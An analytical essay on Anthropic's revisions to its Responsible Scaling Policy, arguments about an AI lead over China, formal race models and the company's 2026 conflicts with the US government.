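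Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a model that meets the test for automated research and the report omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. In April 2026 the company gave the trust the power to request a review in other cases and to approve the reviewers. Reviewers cannot block Anthropic's decisions, so their influence depends on how much the company, its staff and its customers care about the criticism.

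### A three-month lead under each version

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that crosses a danger threshold. The safeguards will take five more months, and a rival will have a similar model in three.

Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have to wait all five months. If its early tests set off a warning during training, it would pause training until it had secured the model. If the model had already crossed the threshold, the company would immediately restrict access to the weights and consider deleting them. It could not offer the model to customers until experts had tried to misuse it and failed. By the end, the rival would be about two months ahead, assuming Anthropic had made no progress while it waited. The rival's carelessness would not change Anthropic's obligations unless it amounted to the emergency in the rogue-state clause.

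Version 2.2 gave Anthropic more ways to avoid the full delay. It could use temporary measures that were quicker to set up and gave the same assurance, such as sending biology questions to a weaker model. If those were not enough, it would have to withdraw the model or, if it could not store the weights securely, delete them. It would also have to stop training other models of equal or greater ability until its security was good enough. But if the rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. The policy did not settle whether a rival three months away was "on track to imminently pass" the threshold.

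Under version 3.0, Anthropic's obligations depend on which capability threshold a model reaches. If the model could help amateurs make known biological weapons, Anthropic would need safeguards as strong as ASL-3, regardless of what other developers do. But version 3.0 omits version 2.2's step-by-step instructions for withdrawing a model or pausing its training if the safeguards are late.

If the model could automate AI research, the rival's behaviour would matter more. If the rival and all other close competitors had strong safeguards, Anthropic would have to wait until its own were at least as good. If the rival were careless, Anthropic would probably not have to wait, since a company three months behind would "soon" have such a model. Even if three months counted as a significant lead, the delay would use it up. If Anthropic considered two months the minimum, it could stop waiting after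 one month, when the safeguards would still be four months away.

By the same arithmetic, a company with a 12-month lead has up to ten months to work on safety. Version 3.0 partly fits the buffer reading, because a longer lead obliges Anthropic to be more patient, but it also fits the race reading, because that obligation disappears when the race is close.

### Which competitors count

The Responsible Scaling Policy discusses "competitors" and "other frontier AI developers" in general. Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 would still apply if every advanced AI company were American. The policy mentions countries mainly as attackers that might steal models and as regulators. Anthropic thinks countries should align their rules so that none gains by being lax. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude in the same month that it published version 3.0, but the policy doesn't mention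 them.

The RSP's general wording weakens its connection to Anthropic's campaign for chip export controls. Anthropic's duty to delay when it is ahead depends on its lead over every competitor, including OpenAI and Google. CAISI put the best Chinese models about eight months behind the best US ones in 2026, so Anthropic's closest competitors are probably American. Even if export controls doubled the gap with China, Anthropic might still lack a significant lead over its American competitors.

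Chip export controls could help more with the promise to match careful competitors. That promise applies only if all developers who have the most advanced models, or soon will, can show they have contained the risk. One careless Chinese company close to the frontier would release Anthropic from it. If export controls kept that company years behind, only the US companies would count, and a US law could require all of them to take care. This would be a precise form of the buffer argument, in which the controls remove a competitor that American law cannot reach. Anthropic does not make this argument in the policy, and it works only if the American companies are careful.

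The policy therefore supports the broad idea that competition from anyone makes a company less willing to stop. It gives little support to the idea that fear of China in particular caused Anthropic to drop its pledge. Chinese developers add to the competitive pressure, but so do the American companies whose progress Anthropic's chip lobbying would not slow and might even help.

### The argument about pausing alone

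Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. Its competitors would continue, and those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to influence policy and do safety research at the frontier.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, defends the change with reservations. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also thinks that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, so a weaker promise from Anthropic could spread too.

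Honesty is a good reason to announce the change openly and in advance, since keeping the old wording and then ignoring it in a crisis would have damaged trust more. But honesty does not show that Anthropic had to give up the promise. Anthropic feared a situation in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones move ahead. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore dropped the old pledge before finding out what it would lose to competitors by keeping it.

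Some press coverage was blunter. Semafor's headline said Anthropic was easing its safety restrictions "to avoid slowing development", and the AI newsletter Transformer used the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". Semafor's description is close to Anthropic's own reasoning, since the company did not want to stop alone while others continued. Transformer's headline slightly overstates the change. Anthropic still promises to delay when nobody else is near or when everyone else is being careful too, though these are the situations in which delaying would set it back least against competitors.

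That is the most serious objection to version 3.0, because people most need a promise to be careful when the temptation to break it is strong. Under the old policy, an employee or investor could know in advance that Anthropic had agreed to accept a loss. Under the new one, they know that it will accept a delay while it remains ahead, but that in a close race with a careless rival it will write a report and then decide what to do.

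Anthropic's argument also applies better to long pauses than to short ones. A company that stopped for three years would probably lose its best researchers and much of its influence, but one that stopped for three months would still have its existing models to study and sell, as version 1.0 had planned. It might lose some customers, but its ability to do safety research would hardly suffer. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to pause for a limited time, with the right to reconsider if competitors continued recklessly. Version 3.0 does not discuss this option.

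The effect on other companies is harder to judge. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all adopted version 3.0 and were within weeks of one another, none would have a large enough lead to be required to delay. If all three could show that they were careful, each would have to remain so, but if one was careless, the others would be free to continue. Under version 1.0, all three would have to stop until their safeguards were ready. Version 1.0 is therefore better for the industry if every company follows it, while version 3.0 protects a company from being the only one to stop.

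One defence of the new rule is that other companies did not adopt version 1.0's promise in a form Anthropic could rely on, and Anthropic could not force them to. A conditional promise can also encourage cooperation, because Anthropic's duty to be careful becomes stronger when a competitor proves that it is careful. But this requires companies to trust one another's evidence about safety. Anthropic thinks the best solution would be for outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Until such bodies exist, each company judges both itself and its competitors.

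In April 2026, after readers questioned the policy's wording, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it to. By version 3.4, Anthropic had added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. The company said the version 3.1 clarification did not significantly change the policy. This is right, because nobody had doubted that Anthropic was allowed to pause, and the clarification did not address critics' question about when it would be required to.

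### Which thieves the security standards cover

Protecting model weights is one of the few measures that both of Anthropic's positions support. Amodei told ChinaTalk that competition with China was a large part of the reason for the RSP's security levels. One would therefore expect the policy to become stricter about state attackers as Anthropic's warnings about China became more urgent.

Version 1.0 required ASL-3 security to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely and theft by states impossible "without significant expense". ASL-4 security would have to make theft prohibitively expensive for states, even with help from the model itself and a significant number of employees. Anthropic expected this to require new research and several years of planning. The details were an early guess, but they fit Amodei's later account.

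The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* narrowed the range of attackers covered by ASL-3. The standard still covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states that attack many targets with common methods. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, whether through new hacking techniques or by recruiting insiders, and about ten non-state groups with similar resources. In its change log, Anthropic called this a clarification of which attackers were covered, but the new version dropped the earlier aim of making theft expensive for any state.

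Version 2.2 excluded more insiders from the security standard. The standard still covered "basic insider risk", which Anthropic defined as risk from people without access to the systems that handle model weights, but it no longer covered anyone who had such access or could request it for a limited time. Those are the employees a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit. Anthropic said it would keep strengthening its protections against these insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

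The RSP's justification was that ASL-3 models should not meaningfully increase what a capable state can do. A government with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps amateurs make known weapons. This reasoning suits the RSP's purpose of preventing catastrophes, but it counts only the harm a state could do with a stolen model, not the months of development the theft would save. Amodei's case for chip controls is largely about those months. By that measure, models would be worth stealing at ASL-3, long before they could help a state build a weapon.

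The RSP's treatment of distillation shows a similar gap. The original security measures for ASL-2 included monitoring for attempts to copy a model through its answers. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024, saying that ASL-2 models were not yet dangerous enough to need it. Sixteen months later, it described Chinese companies' copying of Claude as a threat to national security. Its models had become more capable by then. Anthropic could also take precautions that the RSP did not require, but it did not use the RSP itself to protect the American lead.

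Under Version 2.2, a model able to dramatically accelerate AI development would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop "state-level adversaries" from stealing its weights. Anthropic expected models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to need the same security. It replaced this system in 2026 without having published a full ASL-4 standard.

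Version 3.0 moved protection against states into the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most advanced models have security roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by RAND. Anthropic itself promises to research "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers", but does not promise to have a solution before building the model. It weakened its commitment even though the China argument and the safety promise both call for this protection.

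The most likely explanation is that securing models against state attackers is extremely hard. RAND judged protection against the most capable attackers currently impossible, and a company that promised it without conditions might have to stop development for years. Competition makes such a stop more damaging to the company. But a stolen model would also help competitors catch up, so Anthropic has a selfish reason to spend heavily on security, which it does not have for many other safety measures. The policy does not give outsiders enough information to tell whether Anthropic is spending enough. Version 2.2 included an estimate that ASL-3 security would require the work of roughly 5 to 10% of employees, and version 3.0 has no comparable figure.

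Better security can also make it harder to hold Anthropic to account. Version 3.0 required the company to share complete Risk Reports with all staff with regular clearance, and relied on them to object if Anthropic withheld too much from the public version. In July 2026 Anthropic reduced the requirement to at least 200 employees, partly because some of the information was so sensitive. That leaves fewer people who could leak the company's secrets or notice that it has misjudged a risk.

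In a passage on security in its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic considers "a credible industry-wide safety regime" as an alternative to staying ahead of its rivals. Members would not have to treat one another as threats, so they would need to defend their weights only against attackers outside the regime. If China joined and other countries could verify its compliance, American companies would need less protection from Chinese spies. Amodei has said he expects little from agreements with Beijing, but the policy allows for one.

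## The 2028 scenarios paper and the claim that a lead buys safety

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 without mentioning China. On 14 May, it published *2028* (2026), its fullest account of why a lead over China would be good for safety. ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) noted that the paper came out during a visit by Donald Trump to China. In the paper, Anthropic describes two possible states of the world in 2028, by which time it expects transformative AI to have arrived, and asks US policymakers to bring about one of them.

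### The two scenarios

In the scenario Anthropic wants, US models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, and Chinese AI companies sell only to a narrow group of autocracies. Anthropic says this gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

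In the paper's pessimistic scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind US models. Chinese developers have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or buying them under looser rules, and by distilling US models and using them in their own research. Their models are slightly worse, but Chinese companies and the state put them to use faster. Chinese hackers have broken into more critical infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres are spreading through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough.

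Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the American lead was "at least several months", which is compatible with CAISI's figure of about eight. The scenario Anthropic fears is therefore not far from the present situation. The company's introduction refers to Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself they remain behind. If a lead of a few months counts as neck and neck, the pressures that Anthropic associates with a close race should be affecting American companies now.

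Anthropic expects the lead to grow mainly because of compute. It cites an analysis that Huawei would make only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also argues that the advantage compounds, since a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its models can then help build the next ones. To secure the lead, it asks policymakers to:

- tighten controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and the use of foreign data centres, and spend more on enforcement;
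- punish distillation, make clear in law that it is illegal, and help US developers share information about it with one another and the government; and
- promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese companies have fewer places to establish themselves.

Tighter controls and action against distillation would slow China. Promoting exports would mostly help American companies grow, including Anthropic. None of the listed measures would require American developers to be more careful. Anthropic writes of a "safe" lead and of building it "responsibly", but does not explain what either would involve.

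### The steps from a lead to safety

The paper has a short section on why a close race is dangerous. If Chinese developers are level with US ones or just behind, Anthropic writes, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing. Governments may also avoid regulating AI for fear of falling behind. To get from there to the conclusion that chip controls make AI safer, one has to accept five claims:

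1. Companies and governments take fewer precautions when a rival is close.
2. A longer American lead over China relieves that pressure.
3. Chip controls and measures against distillation lengthen the lead.
4. These measures do not provoke China into a response that cancels the gain.
5. American companies, or their government, use some of the extra time for safety.

Anthropic argues at length that its measures would lengthen the lead. It answers the worry that controls speed up China's chip industry by pointing out that Beijing started its large chip programmes years before the controls and has still not caught up. It answers the worry that controls push Chinese developers to find better methods by arguing that those methods have not made up for the shortage of chips. It says almost nothing about how anyone would use the extra time. In its preferred scenario the lead keeps growing, whereas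 a country that used its lead to be cautious would see it shrink or stay level. This position is closer to Tarun Chhabra's request for as large a lead as possible than to Amodei's suggestion that a two-year lead might leave six months for safety.

Anthropic also objects to calling the competition a race, because that suggests a finish line after which one side has won. It expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" instead. If that is right, the leader can never safely relax.

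Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticised the paper's urgency in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic claimed that a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Ding replied that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubted that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

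If Ding is right about adoption, a lead of a year or two gives a country less power than Anthropic thinks, which weakens the case for controls. A country would also lose less by being cautious, because if it fell a few months behind, it would still have years to put the technology to use. His historical examples are less helpful if AI systems can themselves do much of the work of adopting AI. One reader objected that Ding had hardly considered that AI might rapidly improve itself.

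### What a six-month lead is worth

A lead could give the leader time for safety work. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and halves its speed while the rival continues at full speed. The gap closes by half a month each month, so the rival catches up after 12 months. In that time, the leader makes the progress it would have made in six months at full speed, so it reaches that level of capability six months later than it otherwise would have.

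Now suppose export controls slow the rival to three-quarters speed. The gap then closes by only a quarter of a month each month, so the rival needs 24 months to catch up. The leader makes 12 months' progress in that time, so the delay is 12 months.

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Rival catches up after | Delay by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Full | 12 months | 6 months |
| Stopped | Full | 6 months | 6 months |
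| Half | Three-quarters | 24 months | 12 months |
| Stopped | Three-quarters | 8 months | 8 months |
| Three-quarters | Three-quarters | Never | Grows by 3 months a year |

The leader can delay by exactly the length of its lead if its rival moves at full speed, whether the leader stops or slows only a little. If the rival is slower, the leader gains more delay by slowing gently than by stopping. If the leader slows only to the rival's speed, it can stay careful indefinitely without being overtaken. In this example, cutting the rival's speed by a quarter gives a leader at half speed as much extra delay as doubling its lead from six months to 12.

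This is the best case for Anthropic's argument. In reality, controls take effect gradually, and several competing American companies would have to slow down together. A delay also makes AI safer only if people use the time to test models and improve safeguards.

### A rival that copies, or feels threatened

The example assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on what the leader does, which is false if the rival copies the leader. Suppose half of the rival's progress comes from its own research and half from copying, and the copied half slows in proportion to the leader. When the leader halves its speed, the rival slows to three-quarters of its previous speed. The rival again needs 24 months to catch up, and the leader again gains a delay of 12 months, this time without export controls.

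If Chinese developers depend on distillation as much as Anthropic says, they are partly in this position, and the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than the paper implies. Blocking the copying would still help the leader, because a rival left with only its own research would progress at half speed, and the leader could slow to that speed without the rival catching up. But this advantage would shrink if the rival learned to do the work it used to copy.

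A rival that feels threatened might instead speed up. If controls cut China to three-quarters of its original speed and Beijing then spent enough to recover half of the loss, China would run at seven-eighths speed. It would catch a leader running at half speed after 16 months, and the leader would gain eight months of delay, which is still better than having no controls. Controls backfire only if China ends up faster than it would have been without them. At one and a quarter times its original speed, for example, China would catch up in eight months, and the leader would gain only four months of delay.

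That is a demanding condition, but China could also respond by stealing models, sabotaging American data centres or starting a war. The example does not account for these responses.

### Leads, hostility and safety in a formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled this kind of race well before Anthropic existed. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

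A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. With an enmity of 1, a team thinks losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's skill, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This follows from the second team's choice of whether to overtake. Suppose the leader has safety *s* and a lead of *d*, and the enmity is *e*. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, so its AI would work with about that probability. If it holds back, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. The two options are equally good when *s* = *d*/*e*, so if the leader were any safer, the second team would do better by overtaking.

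With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead cuts the chance to 40%, which supports Anthropic's claim that a longer lead allows more care. Halving the enmity has the same effect. Doubling both would leave the chance at 70%, so in this model export controls reduce the risk only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase the enmity.

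Ding cites this model in doubting that a large US lead would be safer, but the passage he quotes is about the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues found that additional teams usually raise the risk. They also found that the risk can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. For example, with two teams, an enmity of 1, and a range of skill half as wide as the range of safety, the chance of disaster is 75% if neither team knows either team's skill and 83% if both teams know both. Publishing estimates of how close China is could therefore do harm, although a leader that knows it is far ahead can take more precautions.

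In the model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the nearest competitor, and Anthropic's nearest competitors are probably American. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but one can apply their reasoning to each rival separately. If an American rival is 0.2 behind with an enmity of only 0.2, it does not limit the leader's safety at all. If a Chinese rival is 0.4 behind with an enmity of 1, it limits the leader's safety to 0.4. Only the more distant rival would then matter, as Anthropic's focus on China implies. This depends on American companies minding a loss to one another much less than a loss to China, and companies competing for the same customers and investors may not.

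### Whether a lead makes agreement easier

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts about AI safety, and claims their prospects are best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". The US would then have more to offer and more to threaten with. A recent model gives a reason to doubt this.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states competing to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Several of them work at KU Leuven and two at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or "pauses". A state that pauses takes every precaution and loses some speed but can still win, so it is more like a company following a strict version of the RSP than one that has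 stopped.

The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of the AI, and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. There are four kinds of result:

- **Safe Harmony.** Both states fear catastrophe enough to pause.
- **Preemption.** Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
- **Trust.** Each would pause if it expected the other to, but would otherwise race.
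- **Subversion.** The leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake.

A state is willing to pause alongside its rival if the cost of losing control is at least

*W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.

Here *W* is the advantage of winning, from 0 to 1, *s* is the probability that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), *B* measures how much racing increases speed, and *q* is the state's chance of losing if both pause. The cost is measured relative to the value of a safe victory, which is set to 1.

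In a race where the winner gets everything and there is little technological uncertainty (*W* = 1 and *B* = 1.5), two evenly matched states each have a 50% chance of losing, and each will join a pause if the harm from losing control is at least 1.6. If one state leads by 0.2 on the model's scale, its chance of losing falls to 12%, and it will pause however small the harm. The follower's chance of losing rises to 88%, and it will join only if the harm is at least 3.6.

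If both states put the cost at 2, they could agree to pause while they were level, but not once one had pulled ahead, because the follower would have little to lose by racing. On these assumptions, Anthropic is wrong that a large lead makes an agreement more likely.

But a lead can still make the world safer without an agreement. When both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. When a leader with an advantage of 0.2 pauses and the follower races, the chance is about 6%, because the follower usually loses. With an advantage of 0.5, it is about 0.4%. The risk would be zero if both paused, but a leader that is far enough ahead can bring it close to zero by pausing, whatever the follower does.

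Aditya Sinha overlooks this in a column for The New Indian Express, which applies the model to Amodei's later plan to slow AI down. Sinha says the follower stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. He is right about the follower's decision to race, but fewer chips also make it less likely to win.

A follower is also more willing to pause when the advantage of winning, *W*, is smaller. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, a follower 0.2 behind will join a pause once the cost reaches 2.2, rather than 3.6. Sharing AI's benefits with China should therefore make agreement easier, while seeking military superiority over it should make agreement harder. Amodei's entente strategy does both. The scenario Anthropic prefers for 2028, in which Chinese companies are shut out of most markets, is closer to seeking superiority.

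Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple. It has only two states, each chooses only once, and both consider losing control equally bad. They also argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control. Their evidence is mostly American and British, including polls of the US public and an executive order by President Biden. In their model, a follower's fears can decide whether an agreement is possible, but they offer little evidence about China's fears.

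*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which used a simpler game, also suggests that followers take more risks. In each round a player could move one step safely, at a small cost, or one and a half steps unsafely. The game lasted nine rounds on average and had a final prize of 100. A player one step behind could catch up in two unsafe moves if the opponent kept moving safely. Governments have much more to lose than players in a game, so this is weak evidence about how they would behave.

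### When a lead looks like a threat

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing is a mistake even on the assumptions of people who want to race. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. China would then have reason to treat an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete.

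They consider three ways the United States could avoid this and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the US would have no reason to race. The US might hide its progress, but it could hardly conceal such enormous data centres. Or China might think it could still win, but that requires a close race, which leaves no time for safety. On this argument, China has most reason to attack when the US has the comfortable, visible lead that Anthropic wants.

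Anthropic can reply that it expects no single decisive moment, and that a country 12 to 24 months behind would still have its nuclear weapons. Both points make a desperate attack less likely, but the reply is in tension with the company's claims that America has a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" and that AI may soon change the balance of power.

There is no direct evidence of how Beijing would react to a growing American lead, only informed judgements. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

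Katzke and Futerman add that racing would make the AI harder to control, and that even a successful American project would give a few people enormous power. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would do better by racing whatever the other did.

In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their explanation implies that a side racing alone gets 2 and the other gets 0, although the printed table swaps these two numbers. Using the explanation's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. They argue on similar grounds that countries could rely on imperfect inspections.

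The result depends heavily on the payoff for being left behind. If this payoff were −90 instead of 0, a state would need to be about 92% sure that the other would cooperate. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would put the loser at the winner's mercy, so a very low payoff fits their argument better than 0. Cooperation would still be the best outcome, but it would require much better inspections.

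### Race talk and Chinese intentions

In a trust dilemma, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so talking about a race can help start one. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that describing AI development as a race carried risks beyond those of an actual race. It could encourage developers to skimp on safety and governance, and make conflict more likely. They looked for descriptions that would encourage collaboration instead. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued that the idea of an AI arms race was mistaken and created new dangers.

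Ó hÉigeartaigh took this further in a later essay, *The most dangerous fiction*, which objected in particular to the story of a race to an AI that would give one country a decisive advantage. If American leaders believe China is in such a race, they will join it, and China will then have a reason to join too.

Some evidence of this effect comes from the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the idea in advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Lawfare quotes Vice President J.D. Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Such officials might have opposed regulation anyway and found China a convenient argument. Even so, the argument makes restraint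 harder to defend, and Anthropic gives it more authority by repeating part of it.

The aims of China's leaders are less clear. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander calls their strategy "fast follow". By his account, they accept being a year or two behind in models for about a decade while they build up their chip industry. In the meantime they hope to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. He infers that they do not really believe in superintelligence, or they would worry more about the gap. Anthropic's description of Beijing's AI+ programme, which concentrates on adoption, is consistent with his account.

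However, a government that did believe in superintelligence but lacked chips might follow the same strategy. At least one Chinese company is openly more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Alexander himself makes an exception for DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. These company leaders' views do not establish what the Communist Party intends.

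If Alexander is right, American companies have a good deal of influence over whether China starts to race. They could persuade its leaders that whoever builds powerful AI first will dominate the world, an idea Amodei has often suggested. Releasing more capable models may be at least as persuasive as such statements. After Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. He was reacting to what the model could do, which milder language from Anthropic would not have changed.

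### How much of the lead safety would cost

Alexander doubts that the United States needs a large lead to adopt safety rules. The main state laws and proposals of 2025 would require developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report serious problems. He estimated that such rules would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of demands might add another 1%. If America has ten times as much compute as China, it could then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times.

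Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, a 2% cost amounts to three to six days. He cites a projection that selling advanced chips to China could reduce the American advantage to about twofold, which by the same conversion would shrink the lead to between four and seven months. Someone who opposes safety rules because of China should therefore object much more strongly to chip sales, and he criticises David Sacks for doing the opposite.

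The estimate also weakens part of Anthropic's argument. If basic precautions cause less than a week's delay, companies and governments can take them with the lead they already have, without waiting for one of 12 to 24 months. Alexander adds that safety rules might even help the United States stay ahead, since stronger security against escaping AI systems also keeps out Chinese spies.

His figures do not cover the precautions that would cause the longest delays. Waiting five months for safeguards, as version 1.0 of the RSP could have required, would use up most of an eight-month lead. Chip controls matter most for delays of this kind, but Anthropic's paper does not propose any such delay.

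### Supporting controls without wanting a race

Someone can want chip controls and still think that nobody should be racing. Zvi (2025), in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, disagrees with putting victory over China ahead of humanity's survival. But he argues that a government determined to win should at least make a real attempt, which means not giving away its advantage in chips.

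The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was the opposite of what would promote international cooperation. He thought people worried about AI safety sometimes saw a bad outcome as inevitable and then urged others towards it. Another commenter defended Zvi, saying he was showing supporters of a race what their own beliefs implied, while supporting the controls for his own reasons. Both can be right, because an argument may be sound given its audience's beliefs and still leave that audience more committed to racing.

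A third commenter, Thane Ruthenis, preferred to let the US government make mistakes that slowed American AI, even if China gained some chips. He thought China was a follower that would not race unless American companies provoked it. But he accepted one argument for keeping chips in Western hands, that it would make it easier to enforce a ban on dangerous AI research or negotiate one with China.

Alexander makes a related point that the United States could use devices that report where chips are to catch smugglers now and to monitor an international pause later. Katzke and Futerman also think the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. A supporter of controls could therefore present them as a way to slow the most dangerous projects and check that others had slowed theirs. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic presents controls almost entirely as a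 way to stay ahead.

Ding warns that tighter chip controls will damage cooperation with Beijing, especially if governments rely on chips to verify an agreement. Tracking devices in American chips would reveal little about a country that had switched to its own chips.

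## Anthropic's two conflicts with the US government in 2026

Anthropic's argument for a democratic lead depends on the leading democracy using AI better than its rivals would. In 2026 the company twice came into conflict with the US government, whose lead it had worked to protect. In February it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a security risk. In June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which Anthropic had long recommended using against China, to Anthropic's newest models.

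### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. It was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, and it held a $200 million Pentagon contract. Its dispute with the Pentagon was about who sets the terms for using its models. According to Anthropic's account in a later court filing, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. That September, the department demanded access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

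In the last week of February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to concede. According to the German broadcaster DW, military officials warned that they might designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of Pentagon work. They also mentioned the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that could give the military more power over the company's products.

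Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. On surveillance, he objected that "lawful" rules out too little. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of any person's life. On weapons, he said that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. He had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

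Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because a military that depends on Claude has more reason to worry about the uses Anthropic won't allow.

### The refusals and Amodei's earlier limits on democracies

A month earlier, Amodei had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them resemble autocracies. Anthropic's refusal on surveillance follows from this, since an American lead would be worth less if the US government watched its own population as an autocracy would.

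His refusal on weapons was narrower than the essay's argument. In January his main fear was that a handful of people might command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In February he argued mostly that the models were not reliable enough, an objection that better models would remove, though he also said the necessary oversight did not yet exist. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The two uses he refused did not include mass propaganda, which the essay had called illegitimate, and he did not object to lawful surveillance of foreigners.

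So Amodei did not equate democratic leadership with whatever the government wanted, but he asked for few exceptions. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. He also cited the company's record on China as proof of loyalty, including its support for chip controls and the revenue it gave up by barring Chinese-owned customers.

Neither restriction came from the RSP, which Anthropic rewrote that same month. *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic* (Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee, 2026) responds to reports that the company was retreating from safety commitments under pressure from Hegseth. Despite the suggestive timing, Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because other developers might be less careful, and the changes gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for. Anthropic loosened a promise that might have put it behind competitors,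 but kept the two restrictions even though they lost it government business.

### The designation and the two court rulings

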